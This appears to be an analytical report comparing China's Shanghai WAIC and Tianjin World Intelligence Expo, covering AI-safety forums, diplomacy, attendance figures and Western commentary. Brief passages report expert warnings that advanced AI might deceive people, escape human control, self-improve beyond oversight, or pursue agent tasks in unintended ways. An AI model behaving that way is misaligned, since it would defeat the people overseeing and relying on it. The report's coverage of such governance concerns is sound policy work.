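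The car ratings measure product safety, meaning whether a particular machine works without hurting anyone. Much of what people at WAIC call AI safety is also product safety. Yunji, a maker of hotel robots, told Economic Information Daily that its customers used to worry mostly about data leaks but now ask why the AI made a decision and whether they can trace a fault. These questions have little to do with biological weapons or self-improving models.

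Fudan University launched a report on risk and ethics in an age of artificial superintelligence at a WAIC forum on 17 July 2026, according to *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (CGAIG, 2026). One of the report's two publishers was the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which officials had unveiled at WAIC a year earlier. At least one body announced in 2025 was therefore producing work on long-term risk by the next conference.

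### Closed-door talks

CnAISDA held a private dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure on the evening of 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Singapore and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of frontier risk. He argued that trust depended on open methods, shared standards and tests that others could repeat. The participants then discussed how to evaluate models, whether countries could accept each other's standards, and what AI safety institutes should do.

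The public account, I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), mentions infrastructure only in the event's title and reports neither agreement nor disagreement. The meeting's value was probably the contact between people who run or advise safety institutes in countries whose governments distrust each other, but outsiders have no good way to judge that.

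Some earlier private talks produced more. In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by senior Chinese and Western scientists, held a meeting in Shanghai just before WAIC. Participants signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control. It called on developers to provide assurances of safety and on governments to commit to verifiable red lines. The signatories included Bengio, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also met Chen Jining and a vice minister of science on the same trip.

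Concordia AI and several partners, including the Carnegie Endowment and groups at Oxford and Tsinghua, held another workshop alongside the 2025 conference, this one on early warning and crisis coordination. None of these meetings were part of the diplomatic programme, but WAIC gave foreign experts a reason to be in Shanghai in the same week, which is a fairly large part of its contribution to frontier safety.

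### What Tianjin has held

The Tianjin congress and expo have no known declaration, action plan or permanent body on AI governance, although ministers have raised the subject there. In 2019, for example, Wang Zhigang called for cooperation on AI laws and ethics.

The expo's 2026 international programme focused on carbon neutrality, health technology and trade rather than frontier safety and governance. The organisers planned dialogues on the first two with institutions from the United Kingdom, Germany, the European Union and South Korea, according to Tianjin Municipal Government's *2026 World Intelligence Expo to Open in Tianjin, Showcasing Global AI Future* (2026). They also invited guest countries from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian grouping that includes China, Russia and India, and planned trade and technology exchanges for partners in China's Belt and Road Initiative.

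The World Intelligence Expo secretariat listed the 2026 agent security report alongside others on computing infrastructure and industrial operating systems, but gave no title, author or findings. Judging by those other reports, it was most likely a guide for businesses that want to use agents without leaking data or letting attackers take them over, which would make it about cybersecurity rather than frontier safety. The two are harder to separate for agents than for most software, because an agent with access to a power grid could do great damage if someone hijacked it or if it pursued its task in a way that nobody intended.

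Broader totals may include other safety material. Jiemian's *World Intelligence Expo opens in Tianjin with focus on embodied AI* (2026) counted standards among the items on show, and some of these may cover the safety of robots or vehicles. Press coverage of the expo concentrates on industry, as in Xinhua's *World Intelligence Expo spotlights AI's rapid integration into industries* (2026), and a reporter sent to write about robots could easily pass over a half-day session on law or ethics. This also applies to the seven earlier congresses. Thin coverage does not prove that no such sessions took place, but a major text or a regular frontier safety forum would probably have left more of a record.

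Tianjin has people who could speak on frontier safety. Xiong Deyi, a professor at Tianjin University, warned about misaligned models and catastrophic misuse at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in July 2024, two weeks after the expo had opened in Tianjin.

Tianjin also hosted a forum on AI cooperation between China and SCO countries in 2025. It was separate from the expo, which took place in Chongqing that year. The forum was probably held in Tianjin because the city also hosted the SCO's 2025 summit.

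### The World Internet Conference

Frontier-risk work in China also takes place outside Shanghai, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises the conference. In November 2025 one of its expert programmes released a report on risks that could threaten "even human survival". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Zeng Yi led the work, and about 40 experts contributed.

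The report proposes a system centred on the United Nations, because only a few countries now take part in cross-border tests of frontier models. Countries would share testing tools, warn each other of dangers and agree on emergency procedures, which could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of a model. These measures are much firmer than the "prudence" expected of developers in Shanghai's 2026 statement.

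Political leaders paid less attention. The official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and leave out AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The report may still reach the regulator through the conference's organisers. By contrast, WAIC has China's top leaders on stage but softer language in the official text.

### Diplomacy and technical work

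Judged by its official texts alone, WAIC's governance role is mostly diplomatic. WAICO exists chiefly to help developing countries, the 2025 plan had nobody to carry it out, and the 2026 statement is not binding. The forum programme also leans towards business. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when there were more than 100 forums in total. In 2026, AI applications had the most forums, followed by computing power, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*.

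The technical sessions are good evidence that the forums are more than a diplomatic show, which would not need tests of 18 models against red lines or a monitor that reports bad news about both Chinese and foreign developers. The experts and the 2026 statement both covered critical infrastructure, agents and emergency response. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and infrastructure risks. This overlap doesn't show that the forums shaped the statement, because officials may already have been worried about the same things.

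It is less clear whether warnings at WAIC change what Chinese institutions do. Yu Xiaohui raised the danger of AI-assisted weapons there in July 2025. Four months later, his think tank published a 58-page report on AI safety that did not discuss those weapons. The report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank took cyberattacks more seriously and tested 15 coding models for related risks.

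By September 2026, China's AI regulator was warning about both loss of control and biological risks from AI, according to Concordia AI. WAIC may have contributed to this, but some of its speakers also have more direct access to China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who warned at the 2025 conference that self-improving AI could exceed human control, had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier.

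## Foreign guests and Western analysts

Foreign visitors to the Tianjin expo mostly come to sell, buy or look for partners. WAIC draws such visitors too, along with diplomats, prize-winning researchers and some of the Western analysts who write about Chinese AI. These analysts discussed WAIC 2026 at length but have published almost nothing about Tianjin's event.

### Counting foreign guests

Both events publish attendance figures, but the figures cover different groups of people. The Tianjin figures come from two organisers' releases, one from the World Intelligence Congress (2019) and one from the World Intelligence Expo, and from a China Daily notice published before the 2023 congress. The Shanghai figures come from China Daily (2025) and the Shanghai Municipal Government.

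| Event | Reported attendance | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin 2019 | Over 1,450 delegates from 40 countries and regions | Delegates, not said to be all foreign |
| Tianjin 2023 | Guests from 21 countries and regions | People the organisers planned to invite |
| Tianjin 2026 | Over 170 delegates from 70 countries and regions | International delegates, roles not given |
| WAIC 2025 | Over 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions | Chinese and foreign guests together |
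| WAIC 2026 | 432 foreign speakers among 1,568 experts | Speakers, not diplomats or buyers |
| WAIC 2026 | Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations | Official representatives only |

Tianjin's figure of 70 counts only countries, while Shanghai's 102 combines countries and international organisations without giving the number of each, so the two events may have been closer than they seem. Shanghai's figure also covers only official representatives, while a delegate in Tianjin could be a diplomat, an executive or an academic. Tianjin averaged fewer than three delegates per country, so most of its delegations must have been tiny. Some delegates may have come from embassies in Beijing, a short train ride away.

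Descriptions of guests can be imprecise even for a single event. In June 2026, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026) said over 1,400 "international guests" would attend. Yicai Global's *WAIC Highlights Part Two* gave the same number but said the guests were from China and abroad. Yicai's description was probably right, since foreign speakers made up only 28 percent of the experts in the final count.

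WAIC had about two and a half times as many foreign speakers as Tianjin had international delegates of any kind, so it was very likely the larger international gathering.

### What they come for

Tianjin's foreign programme was mainly about business. The United Arab Emirates' ambassador to China, Hussain bin Ibrahim Al Hammadi, spoke at the 2026 opening about cooperation in AI and the digital economy, according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan was a guest country of honour. Zhuldyz Serik, a senior manager at the Kazakh IT start-up cluster Astana Hub, talked to Chinese companies at the expo and invited those working on financial technology, medical technology and software to Kazakhstan. More than 30 "global industry leaders", including Tesla, Siemens and Kawasaki, also exhibited, according to the World Intelligence Expo. All three already do business in China, so they had customers to meet whether or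 not the expo was important internationally.

Some foreign officials in Shanghai wanted much the same things. Bilal Bin Saqib, a Pakistani minister of state, said Pakistan could benefit from Chinese hardware and software, according to *Foreign officials, CEOs see AI opportunities with China at WAIC* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Saqib was especially interested in MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of extreme weather. In 2023, Chinese and Pakistani meteorologists began adapting it to monsoon rain and floods from glacial lakes.

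Shanghai also offers business that only governments can do. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave an opening address there in 2026, and governments signed up to WAICO. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Xi promised in the keynote to provide 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years and to set up cooperation centres with Southeast Asian and African regional bodies. A government that wants some of those places has a good reason to send someone to Shanghai. Officials in Tianjin also talked about helping developing countries, but nobody there is known to have made an offer on this scale.

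### Tianjin's guests in 2019 and 2023

Tianjin's foreign attendance may have fallen since 2019, but the drop from 1,450 delegates to 170 in 2026 doesn't prove it, because the 2019 figure probably includes Chinese delegates. Organisers had invited over 1,200 foreign guests from 30 countries and regions in 2019, according to Xinhua's *3rd World Intelligence Congress to kick off in Tianjin* (2019), but nobody reported how many came. If at least one in six did, there were more foreign guests than in 2026. The number of countries rose from 40 in 2019 to 70 in 2026, so the expo may now attract fewer foreign guests from more places.

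The type of guest has changed less. In 2019, the engineering company ABB and the Boston Consulting Group were among the congress's strategic partners, and General Electric planned to exhibit. According to PR Newswire, the foreign speakers at the 2023 opening were Desmond Lee, Singapore's minister for national development; Anatoly Isachanka, the head of a Belarusian region; and John Edwards, the UK's trade commissioner for China. Lee talked about the Sino-Singapore Tianjin Eco-city, a joint development then marking its 15th anniversary, so Singapore had a reason largely unrelated to AI for sending a minister.

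Western and Japanese manufacturers still came in 2026, as did officials seeking trade. The foreign official Xinhua quoted from the opening was an ambassador, who ranks below a cabinet minister, but short news reports often leave speakers out. There is no sign that the merger with Chongqing's fair gave the event a larger diplomatic role.

### How analysts read WAIC

Western analysts usually treat WAIC as part of the diplomatic calendar. A Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), lists it with that summer's G7 summit and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026), written for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes a conference where Beijing promoted open-source AI as part of its case on global governance.

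Thome's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation covers the most history. It traces WAIC from a tool of domestic policy to a platform for China's bid to lead on AI abroad. Its main evidence, the governance texts since 2024 and the launch of WAICO, supports the argument well. Thome also thinks the pitch to other countries appears to be working, because WAIC's reported online audience grew from about 253 million in 2020 to over 2 billion by 2024. The audience figure is much weaker evidence, because it probably counts repeat views (two billion people would be a quarter of humanity) and doesn't show how many viewers were outside China.

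The shift also had some precedent. Thome notes that Shanghai officials were already presenting the conference as an international platform in 2018. Beijing now has more to offer other countries, including an organisation to join and Chinese models that developers abroad want to use.

The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, collected five specialists' short essays on WAIC 2026. Four wrote mainly about Xi's speech and the policy documents and organisation launched around it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, identified the speech as Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. But Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) in the way international safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a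 consultancy, saw a subtle but meaningful shift, because leaders' speeches used to leave safety until the end. Lu's explanation was that Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so Beijing needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead.

The essays were more sceptical about China's offer to developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thought WAICO was more attractive than China's earlier technology governance bodies, which haven't had much success. But Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries join. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, expected the offer to appeal to the many countries without a leading AI lab, but doubted that Beijing would respect other countries' approaches when they clashed with its politics. Costigan's example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on China.

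Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, was the only one of the five to describe the event first-hand. Leaders spoke in a building across the street from the crowded exhibition, so a visitor could easily see one and miss the other. At the smaller forums, Sacks heard people discuss whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal.

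The longest reports by attendees came from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, and they differ in part on safety. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and saw a network of institutions taking shape, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds model-testing tools and groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of following the rules, and that regulators care most about information security and politically sensitive content. Graylin expected little support for proposals about loss of control, but thought joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects.

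Triolo and Graylin may differ partly because they were describing different people. Triolo concentrated on safety researchers and people who test models, while Graylin drew on labs and contacts close to the regulators. China could well have a growing safety community that has little influence over its companies. Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the legal power to demand access to other developers' models before release. Graylin's account is probably the better guide to what Chinese developers do now.

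### Have Americans stopped coming?

Thome argues that US representation at WAIC has declined as the conference has become more international. Elon Musk debated Jack Ma there in 2019 and remained a high-level participant until 2025. Other speakers in those years included former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Geoffrey Hinton. None of them were at the 2026 conference.

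The absences of Kissinger and Hinton are poor evidence of American interest in WAIC, or the lack of it, because Kissinger died in 2023 and Hinton is a British-Canadian scientist who works in Toronto. The absence of the other two, Musk and Schmidt, is notable, but two people can miss a conference for many reasons.

Foreign researchers kept coming. Yicai Global reported a keynote by Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for work on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. It also listed Turing Award winner Gilles Brassard and Nobel laureate Omar Yaghi as guests. Bengio and John Hopcroft, also Turing Award winners, spoke at a forum on the opening day, where Bengio called for mandatory safety verification, according to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). WAIC reported 11 winners of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal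 in 2026, compared with 12 the year before.

Sutton, Bengio and Brassard all work in Canada, so their attendance is not evidence of an American presence either. But Hopcroft and Yaghi have spent much of their careers at American universities, and WAIC's new academic conference attracted leading researchers from the United States, Japan, Singapore and France, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026). Sacks and some of the foreign participants in the safety talks came from Washington think tanks.

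Thome's point therefore holds for famous American executives and former officials but not for researchers. A firmer conclusion would require the nationalities of all 432 foreign speakers in 2026 and of those in earlier years. The loss of well-connected Americans could still matter for diplomacy, where even an eminent computer scientist can't easily replace them. People Graylin met in Shanghai repeatedly said that US-China talks on AI lacked a figure like Kissinger, with standing on both sides.

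### Tianjin in Western research

The clearest Western piece on the Tianjin expo is *China showcases AI innovation and global cooperation at World Intelligence Expo 2026* (2026), a short news item from Digital Watch, a digital policy service. Most of its content also appears in Xinhua's report on the opening. In three closing sentences of analysis, Digital Watch describes the plan for industrial datasets as particularly important and notes that China uses AI events to build technology partnerships.

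There appears to be no discussion of similar or greater length from MERICS, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), or ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A passing mention in a long report would be easy to miss.

These groups do pay attention to other Chinese conferences. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) drew on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, after that year's Tianjin congress in May. It quotes speeches from the World Peace Forum and the Xiangshan Forum, which cover international relations and security. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) gives a detailed account of a research meeting held the same year Xi sent his letter to Tianjin.

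Tianjin has had slightly more influence through a research institute. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the city government founded the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, or CINGAI, during the first congress in 2017, according to CINGAI's own profile. It is based at Nankai University in Tianjin and produces a yearly report on China's AI industry.

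The 2026 edition, released at the expo, put the number of Chinese AI companies at over 6,000 at the end of 2025 and the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. If the industry figure is right, China passed the 2017 plan's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan about five years early. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) gives a similar company count from the state think tank CAICT, 6,003 as of September 2025. The agreement makes the count more believable, but it also means a foreign analyst can get it without Tianjin's report.

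At least one Western study, *China's AI ecosystem* (2022) from the Stockholm School of Economics, reproduces CINGAI's ranking of Chinese regions by the competitiveness of their AI industries. The ranking considers companies, research, funding, openness to other countries and the responsiveness of local government, among other things. Beijing came first in 2022, followed by Guangdong and Shanghai. Tianjin was not in the top ten, which is some reassurance that CINGAI doesn't simply promote the city that helped to found it. The study cites this regional index rather than CINGAI's yearly industry report, and there is no clear example of a Western study that relies on the report.

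### Why there is so little on Tianjin

One explanation is that the expo matters little to people who study frontier AI. It has no known forum on severe risks and no major diplomatic text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its powerful Kimi K3 model on the eve of WAIC, which gave analysts another reason to write about Shanghai that week. Concordia AI observed in 2025 that WAIC had become a hub for workshops and side events, so an analyst who can make only one trip will also meet more people there.

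Western analysts do study Chinese industry, which weakens another explanation, that they watch models and diplomacy and overlook how China spreads AI through its factories, ports and cities. MERICS's *Industrial policy and technology* lists a report from April 2026 on embodied AI and China's robot makers. CSET built a dataset on the hundreds of members of a Chinese AI industry alliance and found that 63 percent of the alliance's specialist AI companies focused on business solutions and data services.

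Analysts also study industry at WAIC. Graylin reported that more than 200 robotics firms exhibited there and that people in the industry expected many to merge or fail within one to two years. Roughly 80 percent of the assembly work at Unitree was still manual. Graylin thought Washington underestimated China's advantage in hardware and supply chains, and that physical uses of AI were more advanced than many American visitors expected. This supports the view that some people in Washington overlook industrial AI, although Graylin's comments came from a trip to Shanghai.

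The first explanation is therefore stronger. Analysts can learn about robots, chips and national policy without going to Tianjin, but they have fewer ways to see how a city outside the top group of AI centres tries to build an industry. Graylin writes that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Tianjin's investment signings closely fit the first two criteria, and researchers could check a few years later which projects had opened and how many people they employed. Western researchers don't appear to have done this for the Tianjin expo. Its three English names probably made the event harder to research, because a search for one easily misses material under the others.
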